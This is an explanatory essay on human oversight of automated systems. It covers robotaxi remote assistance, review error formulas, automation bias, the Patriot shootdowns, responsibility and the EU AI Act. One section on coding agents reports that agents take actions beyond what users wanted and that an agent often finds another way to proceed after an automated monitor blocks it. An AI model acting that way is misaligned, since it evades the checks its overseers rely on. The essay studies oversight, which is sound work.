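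The assistant also sees less than a person in the car would. A flat picture makes distances harder to judge, and compressing the video can blur small details such as an unlit lamp. The assistant can't lean forward to see past a parked van. Companies give their staff different information. Motional's staff see only through the outside cameras and sensors, while Zoox's can also get the sound the car picks up and its planned actions.

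Assistants also join in the middle of events, without the time to prepare that Bainbridge's plant operators gave themselves. An assistant may have only seconds with one car before moving to another in a different city. Waymo assesses its assistants on speed as well as accuracy, which may discourage them from double-checking.

### How many vehicles one person can help

The number of assistants a fleet keeps busy depends on how often its cars ask for help and how long each call takes:

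busy assistants = cars × requests per car per hour × hours per request

The companies keep these figures secret, so suppose that each of 3,000 cars makes one request an hour that a person has to handle, and that each call takes 30 seconds:

3,000 × 1 × (30 ÷ 3,600) = 25 assistants

With 70 assistants on duty, the company has plenty to spare. They can handle 70 × 120 = 8,400 calls an hour, or 2.8 per car. If calls come in faster than that, the queue grows until the rate drops.

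A company that watches only its average waiting time might think it has enough remote assistants until shortly before the service fails. If requests arrive at random, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 8 seconds at 2.7 requests per car per hour, which customers would hardly notice. At 3.5 requests per car, 10,500 requests arrive each hour, but the assistants can handle only 8,400. After one hour, 2,100 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask for help will wait 15 minutes.

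In the first example, one assistant could serve 120 cars. Robotics researchers call the number of machines one person can handle the fan-out, and it is much lower when each machine needs more attention. A person who has to spend one minute in every five on each drone can handle five at most, and fewer in practice because two may need help at once. The FAA's 2016 rules for small drones let a pilot fly only one at a time unless the agency grants a waiver. The pilot is responsible for the whole flight, whereas a robotaxi assistant has no duty to watch a car that hasn't asked for help.

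A ship moves slowly enough to give its remote operator time to think, but it may take more than a kilometre to stop, and a crossing in heavy traffic can occupy the operator for a long time. If each ship needs ten minutes of attention an hour, one person can supervise at most six. That assumes the busy periods never coincide, but they often would if several ships used the same port.

### The San Francisco blackout

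The staffing calculation works best when cars need help at unrelated times. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. The outage triggered requests for help from many cars at once, just as a common cause can disable several safeguards.

Waymo's cars stopped in junctions and traffic lanes, sometimes blocking each other. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company did not at first disclose how many had stalled. Waymo later gave state regulators some figures, which appear in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Between noon and 11 pm, the 829 Waymo cars operating in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. Some accounts misreported this as more than 1,500 stalled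 cars. After 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

The remaining stops took up emergency workers' time. A stalled Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire, and firefighters at the substation had to move a third. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm, but this did not clear the cars that were already stuck, and the city received the most reports about driverless cars between 6 and 8 pm.

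#### Waymo's explanation

Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published a few days later, that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally request human confirmation that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The blackout caused a spike in these requests, and the resulting backlog delayed the answers. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

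The staffing calculation gives a rough test of this account. If the cars made all 7,000 crossings between 2:18 pm, when firefighters were sent to the substation, and 5:55 pm, and asked for help at every one, they made about 1,900 requests an hour. If the other 2,200 cars in the fleet each asked once an hour as usual, the total was about 4,100 requests an hour. At 30 seconds each, these would have kept only 34 assistants busy.

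The average number of requests explains the backlog only if something else also went wrong. The requests may have come in bursts, or each car may have asked several times. The calls may also have taken longer, since a junction full of stranded traffic is harder to judge than an ordinary one. Calls averaging just over a minute would have been enough to overload 70 assistants. Waymo gave the figure of 70 two months later, and there may have been fewer on duty that Saturday, or fewer with the right certification.

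#### What critics inferred

Outside experts had to work from videos and the company's short statements. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and he blamed an "operational management failure". Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that the episode showed that remote assistance needs to be regulated, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

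In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculated about three possible explanations. The blackout might have cut the cars' wireless connections, the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or the company might have managed its queue badly. Waymo's account of a backlog best fits the third explanation, though it doesn't rule out the others. If several cars block a junction, for example, the order in which the company answers them matters, because helping the car at the back achieves nothing until the one in front has moved.

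Smith also questioned whether a car should be called level 4 if it waits for help in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, because a level 4 car should reach a safe state by itself. Aurora says it requires its lorries to stay safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. But this is difficult in a blackout, because hundreds of vehicles may need somewhere to stop at once.

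#### What changed afterwards

At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised and took responsibility for the communication failures. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company had updated its software to handle dark traffic signals better, revised its response to power cuts and improved its ability to add staff during major incidents. Waymo would not say how many people it had added. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says Waymo also gave its hotline staff more training and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first.

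Since 1 July 2026, California law has required companies to let emergency workers reach a person by phone within 30 seconds. The city also wants companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets and rehearse them with local agencies. Feeding the fire department's "avoid the area" messages directly into Waymo's software would keep more of its cars away from emergencies, but Waymo did not commit to doing this at the hearing.

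Halving the number of questions relieves the queue as much as doubling the staff, and it works immediately. But the cars must then make more decisions at dark junctions without human confirmation. A company can also reduce demand by running fewer cars. Zoox says in its letter that it tracks how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, offers fewer robotaxis, brings in more staff or moves calls to another centre. Taking cars off the road early in a blackout would inconvenience passengers, but it would leave fewer cars to get stuck.

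### A wrong answer in Austin

Remote assistants answered too late in San Francisco. On 12 January 2026, the month after Waymo issued its school-bus recall, an assistant gave a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, an incorrect answer.

At about 7:55 am, a school bus stopped to pick up children on a road with two lanes in each direction, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars passed the bus from behind. The Waymo car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus while the Waymo car waited. The assistant answered no, and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. A sixth vehicle then passed the bus. Nobody was hurt.

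The NTSB has not determined the probable cause and still marked its account as preliminary in September 2026. The agency later added the 25 March incident to the same investigation, according to Audacy. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

Markey's office asked whether a slow connection or the lack of an American licence had contributed. Neither seems likely to be the main cause, because the assistant worked in Michigan, where Waymo's typical delay is 150 milliseconds, and only Waymo's overseas staff hold foreign licences. The assistant may have had a poor view of the bus, looked too briefly or misread the question.

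The companies had all assured Markey that their vehicles would reject unsafe advice. Waymo gave the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. A car can check for that by looking for obstacles. In Austin, the advice was a statement about the bus, and driving on would have been legal if it had been true. The road ahead may have looked clear, in which case a check for obstacles would have given the car no reason to reject the advice.

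The car had already done the right thing by stopping, and the assistant's answer undid it. The assistant was supposed to add a second check, but in practice the answer replaced the first one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software is 95% sure that a bus's signals are active, and that assistants answer this question wrongly 2% of the time. In 1,000 such cases:

- The signals are active in 950, and the assistant wrongly says no in 19 of them.
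- The signals are inactive in 50, and the assistant correctly says no in 49 of them.

When the assistant says no, the signals are still active in 19 of 68 cases, or 28%. A car that drives on after every "no" will often be wrong, even though the assistants are right 98% of the time. If a second assistant also says no, the chance that the signals are active falls to about 0.8%, assuming the two make independent mistakes. They may not if both are looking at the same blurred picture.

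A safer design would treat the two errors differently. Waiting behind a bus that has already switched off its signals wastes about a minute, while driving past one that is loading children could kill somebody. So one assistant's answer could be enough to keep the car stopped, but releasing it against the evidence of its own sensors could require a second person to agree. Assistants should also be able to answer "I can't tell". Asking a second person takes more staff time, and in San Francisco, too many precautionary questions helped bring the cars to a standstill. Companies would have to reserve the extra check for questions like this one, where a wrong answer could be fatal and waiting causes only a short delay.

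## Reviewing and approving the machine's decisions

A remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus's signals were off, overruling a machine that had been right. Anyone who reviews a machine's decisions can correct its errors, but can also replace a correct decision with a wrong one, as the assistant did. This applies to a loan officer who checks a computer's recommendation, a radiologist who checks what software has marked on a scan, and a programmer who approves commands before an AI agent runs them.

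The timing of the review determines what happens if the reviewer is busy, absent or unsure:

| Timing | If the reviewer does nothing | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | The machine waits | Rare actions that nobody can undo |
| Veto within a time limit | The machine goes ahead | Decisions where delay does harm |
| Audit afterwards | The machine has already acted | Many small decisions that somebody can reverse |

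A bank that requires approval for large transfers delays all of them, but no money can be lost on a transfer that is still waiting to be checked. With a veto, the machine's decision takes effect unless a reviewer objects in time. A reviewer who needs five minutes to understand a case but has only two can't make much use of a veto.

Audits come too late for somebody whose benefits a computer has wrongly stopped, but they can reveal patterns that no single case shows, such as a higher rejection rate for one group. Developers can then correct the system. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, as opposed to real-time oversight. Auditors usually check only a sample. If a fault affects 1% of all decisions, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty decision. If the fault affects 1% of decisions about a group that makes up 5% of the population, and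 no one else, auditors need about 6,000 random cases, or 300 from that group, for the same chance. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) therefore recommends samples that represent different groups and include more of the risky or uncertain cases.

### When review reduces errors

Suppose that a machine decides wrongly in a share e of cases. A reviewer corrects a share h of those errors, and wrongly overrides a share f of the correct decisions. The remaining errors are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer introduced:

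final error rate = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

If the machine errs in 1% of cases, and the reviewer corrects 60% of the errors and wrongly overrides 1% of the correct decisions, the final error rate is:

0.01 × 0.4 + 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 1.4%

So review makes the results worse, even though the reviewer catches most errors and leaves 99% of the correct decisions alone. If the reviewer wrongly overrides only 0.2% of them, review helps:

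0.01 × 0.4 + 0.99 × 0.002 ≈ 0.6%

The break-even point is f = eh ÷ (1 − e), or about 0.6% here. It is so low because the reviewer sees 99 correct decisions for every wrong one. With a machine that errs in 10% of cases, the same reviewer could wrongly override 6.7% of correct decisions and still break even. With one that errs in 0.1% of cases, the limit is 0.06%. A reviewer who was useful when the company installed the machine may therefore do net harm once the machine has improved.

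The formula treats all errors as equally harmful. If a missed error does k times as much harm as a false intervention, review reduces harm when keh is greater than (1 − e)f. In the first example, this requires k to be more than about 1.65. A hospital might reasonably accept many needless second looks to find one more tumour. The formula also leaves out the reviewer's pay and the delay that review causes.

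Few organisations know h or f. They are more likely to know how often reviewers overrule the machine, which depends on both. EDPS mentions an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. An auditor can't tell from that figure alone whether the officers were right to follow the recommendations or had stopped thinking about them.

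### People and AI compared with the better of the two

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Every experiment measured how well people and the AI performed separately and together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are closely relevant to human review.

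The researchers used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. A positive value means that the combination did better:

| The combination compared with | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| Whichever was better alone, where that was the person | 0.46 |
| Whichever was better alone, where that was the AI | −0.54 |

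People usually did better with the AI's help than without it, but when the AI was better than they were, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. They illustrate this with one team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. When it was to classify pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%.

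These results set minimum values for h and f. The AI was wrong about 27% of the birds, and people working with the AI were wrong about only 10%, so people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors, or 63%. With the hotel reviews, errors rose from 27% to 31%, so people must have changed at least 4 of every 73 correct answers to wrong ones, or about 5%.

The average of −0.23 is a poor guide to any particular job because results varied enormously between experiments. Most of the experiments also measured something like average accuracy, so they show little about rare errors that could kill somebody. The average is still a strong reason not to assume that adding a person makes a good system safer. Two popular remedies, explaining the AI's answer and displaying its confidence, made no significant difference on average.

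Newer AI doesn't seem to have changed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the details need confirmation. The main result is more believable because it agrees with the earlier, conventional analysis.

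### Automation bias

Automation bias means following a machine's advice when other available information shows that it is wrong. It differs from complacency, which is a failure to look, because a person with automation bias may look carefully at a scan and still see what the software suggested. A reviewer's accuracy without the machine's advice is therefore too optimistic an estimate of h.

In a 2023 experiment that EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a standard category of cancer risk after seeing a suggested category that they believed came from AI. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%.

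Explanations can make this worse, because a plausible reason can make a wrong answer more convincing. EDPS also describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients, some with a recommendation from a machine-learning system. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a short explanation that was easy to follow.

Training in how to use AI doesn't remove the problem either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to check its output critically. Half received advice from a language model that contained deliberate errors in three of the cases, and the rest received advice without these errors. Average diagnostic scores were about 73% in the first group and 85% in the second.

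The experimenters planted errors far more often than a good medical system would make them. This could have made the doctors more suspicious than usual, in which case automation bias is worse in practice. But the doctors had no real patient to examine and nobody to consult, and they knew that a mistake would hurt no one. Those conditions could have made the bias look worse than it is. The experiments show convincingly that wrong advice misleads experts, but they don't measure how many patients it harms.

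#### Do reviewers stop discrimination?

Lawmakers often expect reviewers to catch unfair decisions as well as inaccurate ones. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,400 professionals who made hiring or lending decisions. Some worked without AI, some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that wasn't. According to EDPS, the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the unfair one. They tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether or not anyone had told them what those interests were.

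Recruiters did better in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026). On a measure of gender fairness where higher is fairer, the AI's candidate lists scored at most 0.699, while the candidates recruiters contacted from those lists scored 0.791. Recruiters who searched without the AI scored 0.813, so review removed most of the unfairness the AI had introduced. The two results are compatible because reviewers can make a biased list fairer when their own choices are fairer than the AI's, but they have no special ability to recognise discrimination, and some will add their own.

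### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Reviewers do worst when they have only seconds to decide. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system tracks objects by radar and fires missiles at those it classifies as threats. Its crew can set it to wait for their approval before each shot or to fire unless they stop it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

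On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the Patriot crew believed they were the target. The signal that should have identified the aircraft as friendly did not work. Britain's Ministry of Defence later found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused on recognising typical threats rather than false alarms, and they did not have their full communications equipment, which would have given them a better picture of the aircraft around them. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

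On 2 April 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy Hornet over Iraq and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). The system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers, but did not intend to fire yet. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The crew had a veto in theory, but they didn't realise they needed to use it.

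The US Defense Science Board reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005 and found that the system operated largely automatically and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That approach made some sense against a heavy missile attack, when hesitation could kill the crew. In Iraq, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles. Misclassifying just one sortie in 10,000 would have produced about four false targets. The operators' ability to reject false targets therefore mattered a great deal, but the Army had given them little time, information or practice for it.

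### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that a person must meet to reduce risk. Each can fail while the others hold:

| Condition | What the person needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that really changes the outcome | In Poland, some managers told staff not to override a program that sorted job seekers |
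| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and how to avert it | The Patriot crew could not tell a Tornado from a missile |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | A tired reviewer cannot concentrate on a dull task |
| Fitting intentions | A wish to reduce the risk | Australian officials issued welfare debt notices without proper review, because their targets rewarded volume |

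Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make someone morally responsible for the outcome, and they summarise effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If an employer withholds the power or information that reviewers need, it can't fairly blame them for what the machine does.

Time pressure can remove two of the conditions at once. A person with only a few seconds to react to a warning may not learn enough to judge it, and if they have only a fraction of a second to veto, they may not be able to press the button at all. Reviewers in offices can also have too little time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer anyway and found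 this ineffective and frustrating.

Reviewers who expect to explain their decisions may take more care. But if they have to file a report only when they override the machine, approving its decision is easier, and they may let through errors they have noticed. An employer can avoid this by sometimes asking reviewers to explain their approvals too.

The four conditions help identify why a reviewer misses errors. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is sufficient. The formula is still needed, because even a well-informed, alert and conscientious reviewer may spoil more decisions than he corrects if the machine is very accurate. The policy scholar Ben Green doubts that laws requiring human oversight can make people capable of it.

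### Approving an AI agent's actions

Programmers who use AI agents may review more decisions in a day than a loan officer does in a month. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, was designed to ask users for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later gave the figure as 97%.

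If 99% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They used the agent in a test environment, and one of the requests in each session included a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. They refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%.

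The testers also got worse over a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is approval fatigue, in which people approve so much that they stop paying attention to what they approve. By contrast, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. They seem to look more closely at a plan than at its individual steps, although some probably reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous.

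Anthropic used the study to justify replacing most of these requests with its own automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so real users may be more careful. But even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

#### An automated reviewer

Anthropic's automated check uses an AI model to judge each risky action before the agent carries it out. In the study, it blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

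The review formula works for automated reviewers too. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then with these earlier figures the final error rate is:

0.001 × 0.17 + 0.999 × 0.004 ≈ 0.42%

With the check, the error rate is 0.4%, four times the original 0.1%, but nearly all the remaining errors are needless blocks. According to Anthropic, the agent usually responds to a block by finding another way to proceed. The check reduces total harm if a dangerous action is at least five times as bad as a needless block, and deleting a company's database is much worse than that.

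The agent and its reviewer are both AI models, so they may have some of the same blind spots, which is a form of common-cause failure. Anthropic reduces one such risk by hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer, so that a persuasive but mistaken argument can't influence both. When the reviewer made mistakes in the earlier test, it most often recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had asked for it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

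#### From approving to interrupting

Many users had already stopped approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its agents. According to The Decoder, new users let the agent run without asking for any approval in about 20% of sessions. According to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki, the share rose to more than 40% among the most experienced users, who also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

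Experienced users therefore seem to move from approving actions to monitoring the agent and stepping in. This may make sense because they get fewer pointless questions and may have learned where the agent goes wrong. But monitoring brings back the problem of staying attentive, and an interruption comes too late if the agent has already sent an email. The figures don't show how many interruptions prevented harm, because users may stop an agent to change their instructions.

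### Do agents wear down their overseers?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the way companies build agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They reason that testing before release can't cover everything a flexible agent might do, so somebody has to watch it while it works. That person is usually the user, who is also trying to get a job done and can't keep up with a long, fast stream of commands and explanations. Users start to approve out of habit, and after long use they lose some of the skill they need to judge the work.

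Poor review can create a feedback loop, because AI companies often train their systems on people's reactions. If tired users approve whatever comes with a confident, readable summary, training may reward such summaries whether or not the work is sound. Errors in the next version would then be harder to notice.

The evidence for these steps varies in strength. Anthropic's experiment gives good support for approval fatigue, at least within a session. The evidence for lasting skill loss is weaker, and some of it comes from programmers' own accounts or from studies of other tasks, such as essay writing. Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential" and don't show that it has happened.

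They also respond to three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Their reply is that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. They are right about the difference between search engines and agents, but users are already adapting to some extent. Experienced ones interrupt more, and many examine plans more critically than commands.

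Another objection is that better explanations and records of what the agent did will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but argue that users rarely read them closely, that a wrong explanation can mislead, and that no display can fix a job that lasts too long or rewards quick approval. The medical experiments support this argument.

The third objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers make agents reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this is possible, and that the usual training methods depend on human judgements that fatigue may already have distorted. This is a good argument for keeping oversight now, though it doesn't prove that agents will always need it.

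If software catches six times as many dangerous commands as people do, as Anthropic's results suggest, it may be better to let software do most of the reviewing than to try to keep people alert. Mitchell and colleagues accept automated checks as a supplement to human review. The best reason to keep a person involved is that software often can't know what the user meant. Only the user who asked an agent to "clean up" some files knows whether that included deleting them, and they can answer that question without reading hundreds of commands.

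### Comparing the remedies

Asking for approval only before irreversible steps is the simplest way to reduce fatigue. For example, an agent might edit version-controlled files freely but ask before it deletes a database or sends money. If this cuts the requests in a session from 100 to five, the user will still be fairly alert for each one. Classifying the steps correctly is difficult because several steps that are harmless on their own can together have an irreversible effect. Least privilege, which denies the agent access it doesn't need, limits the damage if the classification is wrong.

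Selective escalation sends only uncertain cases to a person. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the machine produces a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, the machine acts on it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. In some tasks, people who chose from such a set were more accurate than people who chose from all the possible answers.

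Escalating uncertain cases to a human reviewer helps because errors are more common among them. Suppose that a machine makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions, and flags 500 decisions that include 70 of those errors. If the reviewer corrects 60% of the flagged errors and wrongly overrides 1% of the correct flagged decisions, about 62 errors remain: 28 that the reviewer missed, 4 that the reviewer added, and 30 that the machine didn't flag. But uncertain cases may be difficult for people too. If the reviewer wrongly overrides 10% of the correct flagged decisions, the total is 101, slightly more than with no review. Escalation also can't catch errors that the machine makes confidently, so auditors still need to check a random sample of the other cases.

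Having reviewers judge a case before they see the machine's answer protects them from automation bias. It also shows how accurate they are on their own, which helps an organisation decide whether to let them overrule the machine. This suits a radiologist with a few dozen scans to review better than a programmer with hundreds of commands, because the reviewer has to repeat the whole task. Sterz and colleagues note that people are less willing to accept systems that force them to think first. Somebody must also decide what happens when the two judgements differ, or the reviewer may switch to the machine's answer.

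Planting known errors is the most direct way to measure h. Airport security does this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener afterwards whether he found them. It also keeps screeners alert, because they find something more often. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the company could estimate h as 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points. To estimate f, it would also have to check a sample of the reviewer's overrides. The planted errors must resemble real ones and must never take effect. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the scores for other purposes.

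A second reviewer helps only with a suitable rule for disagreements. If either reviewer can override the machine, they correct more errors but also spoil more decisions. The table compares the arrangements for 10,000 decisions with 100 errors. Each reviewer corrects 60% of the errors and wrongly overrides 1% of the correct decisions, and the two make their mistakes independently:

| Arrangement | Errors left |
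|---|---|
| No review | 100 |
| One reviewer checks everything | 139 |
| Two reviewers check everything, and either can override | 213 |
| Two reviewers check everything, and both must agree to override | 65 |
| One reviewer checks the 500 flagged decisions | 62 |

Requiring agreement works well here because false interventions are the larger problem. If a missed error could kill somebody and a needless override wastes a few minutes, it is better to let either reviewer override the machine. The two should also judge separately. EDPS points out that a second reviewer who sees the first one's decision may be biased by it, in which case the second review adds little. In this example, selective escalation leaves about as few errors as requiring two reviewers to agree, but one person reads 500 cases instead of two people reading 10,000 each.

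## Who is responsible, and what the law requires

A company decides how many reviewers it employs and how long they get for each case. It is more likely to pay for careful review if it also pays for the harm that careless review lets through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accident would cost £10 million, and that a £50,000 safeguard would cut the chance of one from 2% to 1%. On average, the safeguard prevents a loss of:

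0.01 × £10 million = £100,000

A company that bears the whole loss should buy the safeguard. But if it expects the courts to put 60% of the loss on the operator, buying the safeguard saves it only £40,000, so going without is cheaper. The operator has good reason to want the safeguard but cannot install it. Few operators could pay £6 million, so much of the loss would fall on the victims.

Holding people responsible for what they can't control can also make them work worse. An operator whose managers blame him for every missed error, but never for a needless override, will probably override too often. But a level 2 driver who could never be liable would have less reason to watch the road. Economists usually recommend putting the cost of harm on whoever can prevent it most cheaply, but that party is often hard to identify when people and machines share control.

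### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argued that a human operator can become a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for an accident over which they had only limited control. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, whereas an operator who takes the blame protects the technology and the people behind it.

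At Three Mile Island, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and within two weeks a newspaper headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and kept the reactor running. The presidential commission criticised these wider failings but still wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

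In her other main case, Air France flight 447, Elish points to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when an accident arises from the handover itself, only the pilot can be counted as having failed. The cockpit design also contributed. At one point the two pilots were moving their control sticks in opposite directions, and neither could feel what the other was doing.

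Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry and because the technicians had no way to see that the machine had malfunctioned.

Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how often operators get more blame than they deserve. The idea has some experimental support. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge imagined crashes in which a driver and an automated car shared control. When both made mistakes, people blamed the driver more than the car.

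The Uber crash in Tempe shows how hard it can be to apportion blame. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She deserved some of the blame because she had been streaming a show. Her conviction may persuade other test drivers to put their phones away, but convicting her gives nobody a reason to fix software that cannot predict where a pedestrian is going. Uber did face some consequences, since it settled with the victim's family and stopped its road tests for nine months.

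### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons wanted to prevent a related problem, in which a machine kills someone unlawfully and no person is responsible. They proposed "meaningful human control", a term that *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36. The term became central to United Nations talks in 2014, but governments have never agreed on what it means.

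The best-known attempt to define it is by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza about when people are responsible for their own actions. Roughly, a person must act through a mental process that responds to reasons and that they have accepted as their own. A severe phobia fails to respond to reasons, while brainwashing produces decisions that are not the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process by which people act, and derive two necessary conditions:

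- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts on which those reasons depend.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

A system can give the right answers without tracking the right facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe image software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. To meet the tracking condition, a system has to behave correctly across a wide range of situations, including ones missing from its test set.

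Responsibility can be traced back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but he is responsible because he chose to drink. The tracing condition fails when one person understands the system and another is responsible for using it. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is up to the commander, who accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. The Boeing 737 MAX had much the same problem, because Boeing knew about MCAS and the pilots responsible for the flight did not.

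On this account, a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is not in control, even though nothing happens without them. Someone who isn't present may be in control if they understood the system and chose carefully where to use it. Engineers can also satisfy the tracking condition by changing the surroundings. If a car can't deal safely with cyclists, for example, a city could give automated cars separate lanes.

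Meaningful control does not guarantee good results. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack meets both conditions and is guilty. The theory also doesn't specify how reliably a system must respond to reasons, or whose reasons count. A regulator would have to answer both questions before it could use the theory to refuse approval. Tracing is especially difficult to apply to large AI models, because their developers can't fully predict what they will do. Nearly all of these models would pass or nearly all would fail, depending on how strictly the regulator read the condition.

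### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act turns similar ideas into legal duties. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or identifies faces. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it.

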